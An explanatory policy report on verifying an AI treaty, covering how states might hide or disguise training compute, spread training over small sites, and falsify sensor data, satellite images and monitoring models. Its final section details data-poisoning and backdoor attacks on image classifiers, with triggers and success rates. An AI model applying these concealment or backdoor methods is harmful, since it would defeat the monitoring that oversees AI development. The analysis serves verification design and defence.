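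Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May 1999. They measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, according to the State Department's report, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They found almost nothing but bare rock and no sign that anyone had installed equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* summarises the conclusion that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor but could house one after substantial changes. A second team found the tunnels still empty a year later, according to the State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

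The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that sceptics argued North Korea might have removed equipment, since satellites had seen more vehicles and people at the site before the first visit. The State Department replied that construction had not reached the stage for installing nuclear equipment. The tunnels' purpose remains unclear. NTI reports a claim, from a single defector, that they carried fumes from a uranium mill about 30 kilometres away.

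The price is also disputed. North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, which NTI values at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded. Officials insisted the food was humanitarian aid. The United States had already donated 500,000 tons in 1998, so the increase was only 100,000 tons, worth about $50 million at the same price. The nine-month wait between the newspaper report and the visit probably mattered more than the money, as did the damage to congressional support for the Agreed Framework.

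There is no good evidence that North Korea dug the tunnels as a decoy, but they had much the same effect as a successful decoy. American officials later accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, a different route to a bomb, and nothing learned at Kumchang-ri could have ruled that out.

### Do decoys give the state away?

A state that builds 200 imitation data centres may attract attention it would otherwise have avoided. In the earlier example, the monitor's operator would expect about 105 alarms and get 295. The excess would be strong evidence that something was wrong, although it would not show which buildings were real. A government that appears to be hiding something also runs a risk. Iraq was invaded in 2003 after being accused of hiding weapons it no longer had.

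Inspectors also learn from each wasted visit. On average, about 13 of the first 20 visits would be to decoys (20 × 190/294.7). Engineers could use those 13 examples to retrain the monitor or design the second test. To prevent this, the state would have to vary its decoys, which would make them more expensive.

The decoys might also breach the treaty, but the concealment clauses in the nuclear treaties do not mention decoys. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state under challenge to make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. At a decoy, the state could do this by letting inspectors in, and it could then complain that the request was unfounded. A council would probably not call a request abusive if it was based on convincing images, but an accuser might hesitate to request another inspection after several had found empty buildings.

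Negotiators could keep decoys from using up the inspection quota by forbidding imitations of restricted facilities and not counting visits to proven decoys. They would still have to distinguish a decoy from an ordinary building with large cooling units and a fence. A state could encourage its companies to build refrigerated warehouses and small, permitted data centres that resemble prohibited data centres. These buildings would break no rule and earn money, and inspectors who visited them would find a legitimate business.

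## Could AI training be hidden or disguised as other activity?

A state that wants to train a prohibited AI model could keep the site secret, so that monitors do not know the building contains AI chips. Or it could acknowledge the site and give a false account of it, for example by calling it a cryptocurrency mine. Monitors have to search a whole country to find a secret site. If the site is acknowledged, they already know where to look and can compare it with what the claimed activity would need. Refuting a false account can still take years, as it did with the Soviet weapons programme inside civilian industry.

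Neither method has yet been tested under an AI treaty, so most estimates of what a state could hide come from scenario analysis, as the early estimates for nuclear tests did.

### Power, cooling and size

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a site with more chips needs a larger power supply and more cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the equipment that sites of different sizes need with what ordinary buildings have. The table combines its findings with a power estimate for the largest site from *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). The last column comes from Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic).

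| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Outward signs | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or ground | Resembles a hospital, hotel or supermarket | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Too much cooling for a building of about 2,000 m² | 28 hours |
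| 100,000 | 150–200 MW | Much more of the same equipment | Substation, large transmission lines, strong heat | 3 hours |

The power figures imply 1 to 2 kilowatts per chip, depending on the chip and on how much supporting equipment the estimate includes.

Cooling towers make the 10,000-chip site conspicuous. Only 3% of US commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A 1,000-chip site doesn't need a cooling tower, and its chillers look like those on many other buildings.

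Electricity records have a similar limit. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws almost as much power at night as during the day, but cold stores, telephone exchanges and paper mills also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Monitors would also need the local electricity company's help to see the records, and a state could avoid the grid by generating its own power.

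Small sites matter because, as the last column of the table shows, a hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the draft treaty's limit in under two weeks. Competing with the leading AI companies would take much longer. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. At the same speed, a training run of that size would take about 11 weeks with 10,000 H100-equivalents and about two years with 1,000.

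### Clymer's satellite classifier

The main evidence that satellites can find larger data centres is a satellite-image classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample. It missed all four of the smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four misses are weak evidence about small sites in general, because a classifier with a 50% chance of detecting each site would miss all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

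Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the sample contained. A classifier that detects 80% of large sites would find all of them about a third of the time if there were five, but almost never if there were 50. They also give no false-alarm rate. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

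More computing also fits under a limit in megawatts each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for three years, a new 10-megawatt site could hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000 (1.6³ is about 4.1).

### How large a site could a state hide?

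Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips if it had the chips. Such a cluster needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. They expect the state could also disguise any extra cooling equipment the chips required. Six megawatts falls in the gap in Clymer's sample, so his test neither supports nor contradicts their view.

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about larger sites in their 2025 draft treaty. They rate satellites and power monitoring as very useful for international verification at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above. At 1,000 they rate satellites as only somewhat useful, and at 100 they count on neither method. Under their timetable, governments would locate every cluster above 10,000 on the treaty's first day and every cluster above 1,000 by the tenth day. But governments would also have declarations, sales records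 and inspections, so the timetable is not an estimate of what satellites alone could find.

Koopmanschap and Barten agree that monitors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, they think monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a country might be able to hide 5,000 chips even if monitors would find most sites with 10,000. The main uncertainty is how much deliberate concealment helps, which nobody has measured for data centres. The nearest comparison may be Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, whose hidden cooling system could have cooled roughly 12,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents. But the reactor never operated, so Syria never had to hide its heat, whereas a data centre would release heat every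 day.

### Cover stories for a known site

A cover story has to explain whatever monitors can already see, which is usually the power supply and the cooling.

An AI data centre with tens of thousands of chips could pass for a cryptocurrency mine in both its electricity use and its heat. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average is 75 megawatts, and the largest sites reach 500. But Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that cannot train AI models, and their machines exchange very little data. An inspector who saw AI chips joined by fast optical cables would know that the mining story was false. A real mine also earns coins in proportion to its computing, so an inspected state might have trouble showing the income.

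Commercial cloud computing is the most convincing cover story because the building really is a data centre. According to Scher and Thiergart, more than 80% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI. Inspectors who recognised the chips would see through a claim to be hosting websites, so a state would do better to claim that it was running finished AI models for customers, which the draft treaty permits. The chips, cooling and technicians could then be the same as for training. The main physical difference is that training requires much faster connections between large numbers of chips. If the site has those connections, monitors need evidence of what the chips are computing, and the state may falsify the workload records too.

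A state could claim that a large power line to a hidden data centre serves heavy industry. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has been secretly converted into a data centre. Smelting uses about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of aluminium, so a plant drawing 150 megawatts should produce about 90,000 tonnes a year. Satellites and trade records could show whether that much metal was leaving the site. The state could defeat this check by running a real smelter and diverting only part of its power to AI chips, since the shortfall in output might be due to an inefficient smelter.

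A military site needs no cover story, because the state can refuse to say what happens there. The military can also supply its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Putting the chips underground hides the building, but their heat must still be removed, so monitors can look for vents and water pipes. Nearby sensors might also pick up vibrations from pumps and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten see such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for sites, and think vibration dampers could defeat them.

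The table compares what each activity would need with what AI training needs.

| Claimed activity | Chips | Networking | Cooling | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | Different for Bitcoin | Much slower | Similar amount of heat | A few technicians, no AI researchers |
| Running finished AI models | Often the same | Often slower | The same | Similar technicians |
| Heavy industry | No AI chips in bulk | Ordinary | Different equipment | Many workers in other trades |
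| Secret military work | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Needs vents or water pipes if underground | Vetted and hard to interview |

All these cover stories, except the claim that a site is running AI models rather than training them, are likely to fail once inspectors get inside. The state therefore mainly needs a story good enough to prevent an inspection.

### Data centres on the seabed

A state might also put the chips under the sea, where seawater would carry away the heat. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model there with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips would sit in sealed pods, with cables running to the shore.

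Existing projects are tiny in comparison. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney in Scotland, using 240 kilowatts. Fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, perhaps because the pod was filled with dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to knock cables loose. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. Only the Chinese company Highlander now operates underwater data centres commercially. Its newest site, near Shanghai, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and is not fully submerged.

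The site that Teague and colleagues imagined would need 75 to 100 pods of 2 megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Submarine cables already carry much more power than the whole site would need, so the main difficulty is repairs. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. On land, a technician can unplug or clean a faulty optical connector, but nobody can do that inside a sealed pod, so the state would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays.

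Once the site was running, satellites would probably not notice its heat. The warming of the water depends on how fast the current carries the heat away:

temperature rise = heat / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

Suppose 200 megawatts of heat enters a current of 0.17 metres per second across a site 100 metres wide, and mixes to a depth of 10 metres. Seawater absorbs about 4 million joules per cubic metre for each degree, so the temperature rises by about 0.3°C. Natural variation would mask a change that small, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would make it smaller still. The heat would be harder to hide in a calm lake, where even 150 megawatts could warm the water by 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when less of the water mixes.

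Sound is slightly more promising. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 cycles per second, and Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so the microphone would usually have to be inside them. The microphone also could not identify the source, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. A small robotic submarine could photograph the pods with sonar, but an alert state would probably notice it.

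Monitors would have a better chance of detecting the pods during construction. The pods would require pressure vessels similar to those of full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Satellites can track these ships even if their crews switch off the transponders. Tracking would not help if the state had laid the cable before the treaty or disguised it as part of an ordinary commercial project, though frequent repairs would still bring ships back to the site.

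Teague and colleagues conclude that a data centre would be much harder to hide on the seabed than in a mine or an ordinary industrial building. That seems right for a large training run, although they analysed the options on land in less detail.

### Training spread over many small sites

A state could also avoid large sites. The chips in a training run normally exchange data at hundreds of gigabits per second, which is why companies put them in the same building. Distributed low-communication training, or DiLoCo, greatly reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps and then sends out a compressed record of the changes. The network averages the changes from all the sites and updates every copy, and then the process repeats.

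Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator to estimate what this method could achieve if no site had more than 16 H100-equivalents, the draft treaty's limit for unregistered clusters. The simulated sites had ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connections and up to about two years to train.

Spreading the chips across many sites wastes some of their computation, mainly because the copies of the model diverge as they train on different data. The simulated network needed 101 sites to match the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It ran at 26% efficiency, so it performed about 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations to get the benefit of 2.1 × 10²⁵.

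Each site also has too little memory to hold a large model, so the network loses further efficiency by giving a smaller model far more training than is optimal. The last column of the table shows how much computing a single data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

| Operations, after losses from spreading out | Sites | Cost of hardware | Operations needed in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
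| 10²⁴ (draft treaty's limit) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Breaking the draft treaty's limit would be cheap, but building a leading model this way would be expensive. Going from 101 to 4,706 sites raises the cost about 42-fold but less than triples the figure in the last column.

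The larger estimates are also uncertain. The largest published model trained with this family of methods, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Rahman took the main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many copies. The simulator also assumes that the state has enough good training data. However, the methods are still improving.

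Satellites would have almost no chance of spotting a site with 16 chips. Monitoring internet traffic would not help much either, because each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, well within the capacity of an average American home connection.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) describes a change to the draft treaty. The draft already forbade linking small clusters to train a model together, but inspectors who found one cluster might be unable to prove that it belonged to a network. The draft also measured clusters only by computing speed, so a site could stay within the limit with 50 older Nvidia A100 chips, which have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s. The new rule requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, whatever its speed.

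MIRI estimated that the rule would force an evader to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost. In the full paper in May, Rahman kept the fivefold estimate but put the extra cost at about 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. The rule would not affect the simulator's cheapest setups for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, which use 16 H100s per site, exactly the new limit.

Using more sites also increases the risk of exposure. Suppose each site has an independent 1% chance of being discovered during the training run. A network of 34 sites then has a 71% chance of staying completely hidden (0.99³⁴), but a network of 625 sites has only a 0.2% chance. A state could improve these odds by putting the chips in army bases and having soldiers maintain them.

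A state that can hide larger sites would not need hundreds of them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of splitting a training run on 100,000 chips among 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. They think a state intent on breaking a treaty could easily afford a cost increase of, say, 30% from the split. If they are right that a state could hide each 5,000-chip cluster, the size of the largest site that satellites miss does not firmly limit the total computing a state could hide.

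### Counting chips instead of buildings

A state has to get its chips from somewhere, however it arranges its sites, so Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on the chips themselves. Fewer than 20 factories are necessary for making advanced AI chips, so monitors could count new chips as they leave the factory. This count works equally well if the chips are later spread across many buildings.

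Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It traced only 15% to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large facilities. Of the other 4.5 million chips, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

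Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving around a million unexplained, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, since a million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000. Even if governments accounted for 99% of the 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would still be missing. The limit also assumes that known owners have not secretly moved or lent out their chips.

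Smugglers may have sold some of the missing chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may not appear in any of the financial and supply records that investigators would normally use. States that expect a treaty may also stockpile chips before it takes effect, or refuse to count those in military data centres. The treaty would make a stockpile more valuable, because old chips stay useful longer if nobody is allowed to develop much better ones.

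Rival governments also have to convince each other. If China suspects that an American cloud company secretly works for the US government, it learns little from knowing that the company owns a chip. China would want to see the chip in a monitored building, and the United States would want the same of Chinese companies.

Whistleblowers could reveal what the records leave out, but specialists disagree about how far to rely on them. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification at every size from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Rahman, writing for the same institute, rates them as highly effective against companies and other private groups but "low" against states, because one country's programme cannot easily reach people inside another country's secret project. Rahman rates a registry that tracks chips' locations as "medium" against states.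 All these ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

Past secret weapons programmes give some support to both views. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after about 16 years, whereas an AI training run might take a few months. Barnett observes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so other governments might notice a secret AI project if several stopped publishing or changed jobs. These signs would become less useful if AI systems took over much of the research.

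### Secret government projects in AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. The group, which writes detailed forecasts and plans for advanced AI, presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In an online discussion of the plan, one reader argued that it relied too much on controlling giant data centres, because researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough. The reader wanted restrictions on publishing such work. Another participant replied that the plan already included significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress.

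A third participant thought that restricting publication would not solve the problem. The American and Chinese governments could probably each build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than any outsider. If both learned of a very efficient algorithm, either could secretly use it to run superintelligent systems. The agreement would then hold only if each government was too worried about the danger to try.

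The importance of hidden computing therefore depends on the algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, 10,000 hidden chips could do after three years what would have taken 270,000 at the start (3³ is 27). If a treaty allowed such progress to continue, its monitors would have to find smaller and smaller sites, which are the hardest to detect by satellite.

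## Can declarations, sensor data or training data be falsified?

A state can also change the data that would reveal a violation instead of hiding the violation itself. Many people and systems handle treaty data before an automated monitor analyses it. The inspected state writes the declaration and hosts some of the sensors. A network carries the readings to an archive, and people label some of them so that developers can train a model.

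| Point in the chain | Who could most easily change the data | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The inspected state | Independent measurements and foreign records |
| Sensor | The state that hosts it | Seals, tamper-indicating enclosures, a second instrument |
| Transmission | Anyone with access to the network | Digital signatures and time stamps |
| Image archive | Its staff or an intruder | File fingerprints that other parties hold |
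| Labels | Whoever supplies the training examples | Tests on separately collected data |
| Trained model | Its developer or an intruder | Control over how it was trained |

### Checking a declaration against measurements

A visit by inspectors did not expose Iraq's false declarations about its biological weapons, but a comparison with foreign suppliers' records did. The IAEA routinely checks states' accounts of their nuclear material. According to its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), inspectors count fuel rods and containers, measure some of them with radiation detectors and compare the results with the accounts. Counting reveals a missing container, and weighing a container or measuring its radiation can reveal that it is partly empty, to within a few per cent. A state might remove a little material from many containers over a long time, so the IAEA also sends samples to laboratories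 whose measurement errors are typically below 1%.

Suppose a state declares 1,000 containers of 10 kilograms each, but every container is 1% short, for a total loss of 100 kilograms. A detector with a 3% error cannot reveal the shortfall in one container. If the errors are independent, averaging over 100 containers reduces the error to 0.3% (3% / √100), and the loss becomes clear. But averaging does not remove an error that all the measurements share. A state that could shift the detector's calibration so that it always reads 1% high could therefore hide the loss without forging any readings.

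### How inspectors protect their instruments

Tolk (2015) explains in *Authentication in Arms Control* that authentication covers both the equipment and the data. Inspectors need to know that their hardware and software accurately report conditions at the site. They also need to know that the data came from that equipment during the right period and that nobody has altered it since.

Inspectors use seals to protect equipment and containers. One common type is a loop of wire whose ends meet inside a small metal cap with unique markings on its inner surface. According to the IAEA, an inspector checks the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters, where staff examine it. In 2009 the agency checked 19,662 seals this way and another 8,532 on site. This kind of seal does not stop anyone from opening a container, and it reveals the opening only when an inspector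 returns.

A skilled team might also open a seal and repair it, or replace it with a copy. DSIAC describes a prototype seal from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, made of a material that visibly "bruises" when someone tampers with it. The IAEA has developed a seal with etched patterns that are meant to be impossible to copy unnoticed. In an article published by the Acronym Institute, critics complained that the agency had adopted seals designed for domestic American use with only minor changes. Domestic seals mainly have to reveal tampering by a thief or a dishonest employee, whereas treaty seals have to reveal it when a government owns the building and can practise on copies for months.

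The IAEA puts its surveillance cameras in tamper-indicating containers, with batteries in case someone cuts the power. A protected core inside each camera holds the optical sensor and the secret cryptographic keys. Around 2016, the agency had more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors around the world.

To protect the data itself, a sensor can attach a digital signature. The sensor holds a private key, and everyone else has the matching public key. A toy version with very small numbers shows the principle. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 33. To sign the reading 4, the sensor calculates

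4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

and sends the reading 4 with the signature 16. The recipient calculates

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

This matches the reading. If someone changes the reading to 5 in transit, the two no longer match, and they cannot calculate a new signature without the private key. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the private key from the public one with current methods.

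An older method of authenticating sensor data uses the same secret key for signing and checking, so any country able to check a reading could also forge one. Because this is a serious flaw in a treaty with many members, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a paper from Sandia, recommends public keys for the test ban's network of sensors. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, an earlier paper by the Sandia mathematician Gustavus Simmons, considers how two countries that each assume the other will cheat could trust the same data. The inspected state wants to read everything the sensor transmits, in case it is also being used to spy, and signatures allow this because they do not require the message to be secret. Simmons also discovered that a sender can hide a short message inside some kinds of signature, which is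 one reason host states also want to examine the equipment.

An old reading's signature remains valid, so a state could record readings and resend them later. To prevent this, the sensor also signs the time and a serial number. Draelos, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, recommended also signing the commands sent to monitoring stations, since a forged command might switch a sensor off or make it less sensitive. Stations should also store recent data so the central office can replace anything lost or altered in transit.

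Many seismic sensors outside the test-ban network have weaker protection. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) describes how a Greek team interrupted and falsified data from networked seismic sensors. The CTBTO sends its data through encrypted links, which makes such attacks very difficult. But when analysts supplement the official network with other stations, as they did with the alleged Chinese test of 2020, their findings also depend on those stations' security.

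### Stuxnet and the limits of a signature

A valid signature shows that nobody altered a reading after the sensor signed it, but not that the sensor observed the real scene. A camera pointed at a large photograph of an empty hall would sign every picture correctly. Simmons assumes that the measuring system itself is sound, so the analysis does not cover this kind of deception.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, deceived the operators of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel created it, though neither has confirmed this. Ralph Langner, a German security engineer who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal centrifuge readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. Digital signatures from the controllers would not have exposed the deception,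 because the infected controllers would have signed the replayed readings.

Software could have detected the loop by checking for exact repetition. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, and random noise makes each reading equally likely to be any of four values. Two separate 21-second recordings would match exactly by chance about once in 4.4 trillion comparisons (4²¹). However, a forger who expects this test can add fresh noise to each repetition.

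Data from an independent sensor is harder to falsify. The IAEA's cameras at Natanz, which were not part of the plant's control system, recorded workers removing about 1,000 centrifuges over several months from late 2009, according to press reports. The cameras could not show why the centrifuges were removed, but a later version of Stuxnet, which varied the speed of the rotors, may have been the cause.

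Inspectors can also install duplicate instruments, but these add little if the same trick works on all of them. A camera paired with a neutron detector is therefore better than two identical cameras.

Another safeguard is to test the sensor with inputs that the state cannot predict. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording how an untampered instrument responds to a random series of settings, including abnormal ones. Inspectors would later repeat the series on the instrument in the field and compare the results. This tests the hardware and software together, but tampering that takes effect only under rare conditions could escape detection. If one combination of settings in a million activates the tampering, a test of 10,000 random combinations has only about a 1% chance of triggering it.

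*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), an earlier version of the study, notes that specialists have tried to make treaty equipment easier to authenticate by keeping the hardware simple and the software clear. Neural networks make authentication harder because inspectors cannot tell what a network will do by reading its millions of weights, whereas they can read a short program line by line.

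### Iran's removal of inspectors' cameras

A state can also cut off the data altogether. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA recordings from cameras it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, although it let the cameras keep recording. That June, apparent sabotage damaged a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj. Iran removed the agency's four cameras there, and when inspectors saw them again, the recording medium from one was missing.

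In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment. About 40 cameras remained, but they did not cover the same activities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that within three or four weeks the agency would be unable to restore its "continuity of knowledge", meaning an unbroken record of what Iran had made and where it was.

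If a workshop can make up to 50 centrifuge rotors a month, each year without cameras leaves up to 600 rotors that inspectors cannot account for. Reinstalling the cameras does not reduce that number. Inspectors have to reconstruct the missing period from the state's own records, which the state has had time to rewrite.

Encryption and seals can't prevent a state from interrupting the flow of monitoring data. The safeguard has to be in the treaty, which could allow an immediate inspection after a gap of a certain length. The rule would need some tolerance, because cameras also fail for innocent reasons. Iran removed its cameras openly, so other governments at least knew about the gap. A state that wanted to avoid attention might instead use a series of short power cuts and equipment faults.

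### Faked satellite images

The monitoring state controls its own satellites, so an inspected state cannot easily insert false images into their data. The inspected state has more opportunity if the monitoring state also uses commercial images, images from social media or images supplied with the inspected state's declaration.

In 2021 Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and his colleagues showed that software could generate plausible fake satellite images. They trained a neural network to redraw a neighbourhood of Tacoma, Washington, keeping its street layout but filling it with buildings and greenery that resembled those of Seattle or Beijing. The researchers compared real and fake images and found differences in colour, texture and sharpness that a detector could use, though newer generators may not leave the same traces.

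Fake images spread widely during the 2026 war with Iran. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* describes one, posted by the newspaper Tehran Times and seen by millions of people, that supposedly showed destroyed American radar equipment at a base in Qatar. Researchers found that it was an AI-altered version of a 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. A row of cars was parked in the same positions in both images, much as Stuxnet's readings repeated exactly.

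Another fake image appeared to show that American and Israeli aircraft had bombed a painted outline of a plane. It contained meaningless coordinates, and journalists detected an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI. A state preparing a forgery for a treaty dispute would probably avoid both mistakes by copying real coordinates and using a generator that adds no watermark.

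Comparing a picture with an independent image is a stronger safeguard. When pictures appeared to show the terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire, the satellite company Vantor used its own images to show that the pictures were false. Under an equivalent rule, a monitor would never raise or dismiss an alarm based on a picture without a supporting image from a second satellite. This takes time, and clouds may delay the second image.

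Convincing fakes also help a state deny genuine evidence. To answer such a denial, an archive needs to prove that its images have not changed. When an image arrives, the archive can calculate its fingerprint, a short number that would change if anyone altered a single pixel. The archive then gives the fingerprints to other treaty parties, who learn nothing about the images from them. This would be especially useful for old baseline images, which a state that had built slowly would most want to replace. Like a signed reading, a fingerprinted image could still have been fake when it arrived.

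### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Data poisoning means planting false or crafted examples in a model's training data. It can make the model worse overall or create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. According to Defense One, Chinese military writers have proposed feeding corrupted examples to an opponent's AI. Arms control specialists have begun to study the threat. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), a presentation at a CTBTO science conference, lists poisoning as one of four ways to attack AI analysis of satellite images.

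Poisoning can be hard to notice if the test images come from the same source as the training images. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes experiments with radar images of eight types of military target. The researchers changed one background pixel to carry information about the target type, and the model learned to rely on it. The model then classified 99.3% of altered test images correctly, but only 92.7% of clean ones.

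A faint pattern spread across the background did more damage. A model trained on such images was right on 99.9% of altered test images and 82.2% of clean ones. An operator who had only altered images would expect about one error in 700, but the model made more than one error in six on clean images. The attack assumes that someone can edit the training images, as a state might if it supplied pictures of its own declared equipment. The safeguard is to test the model on images from a source the state has never handled.

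*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) credits Brewer and colleagues with the first backdoor attack on satellite-image models, which used a white square of 25 by 25 pixels as the trigger. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) reports that the experiments used images of land use and of roads. The success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which categories the attackers wanted the model to confuse. Two existing methods for finding and repairing the damage were generally ineffective.

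In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, the square would be only 7.5 metres wide, and a state could paint it on a roof. An adversarial patch has to exploit weaknesses the model already has, and the earlier tests suggested it might need to span about 50 pixels. A backdoor trigger can be simpler because the attacker has trained the model to respond to it. But a white square would be easy to see in the training images, and an analyst might wonder why so many of them were mislabelled.

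Dräger and colleagues tried to hide the trigger. Their method separates an image into a coarse, blurred version and the fine detail, then replaces 40% of the blurred version with another picture. The detail stays the same, so the change is hard to see. They altered 30% of the training images this way and gave each a false label. The table compares their more successful trigger with Brewer's on one widely used network. When trained on clean data, that network classified about 96% of images correctly in the smaller collection and 95% in the larger one.

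| Training images | Trigger | Accuracy on clean images | Images with the trigger misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | White square | 84% | 45% |
| 1,050 | Blended picture | 94% | 89% |
| 5,000 | White square | 93% | 94% |
| 5,000 | Blended picture | 94% | 98% |

With the blended trigger, the network still performed well on ordinary images, so a routine test would have given little warning. But the last column counts every mistake on altered images as a successful attack, and the main results don't show how often a network trained on clean data would misclassify the same images. Blending in another picture might cause errors in that network too, so the backdoor may not have caused all of the mistakes.

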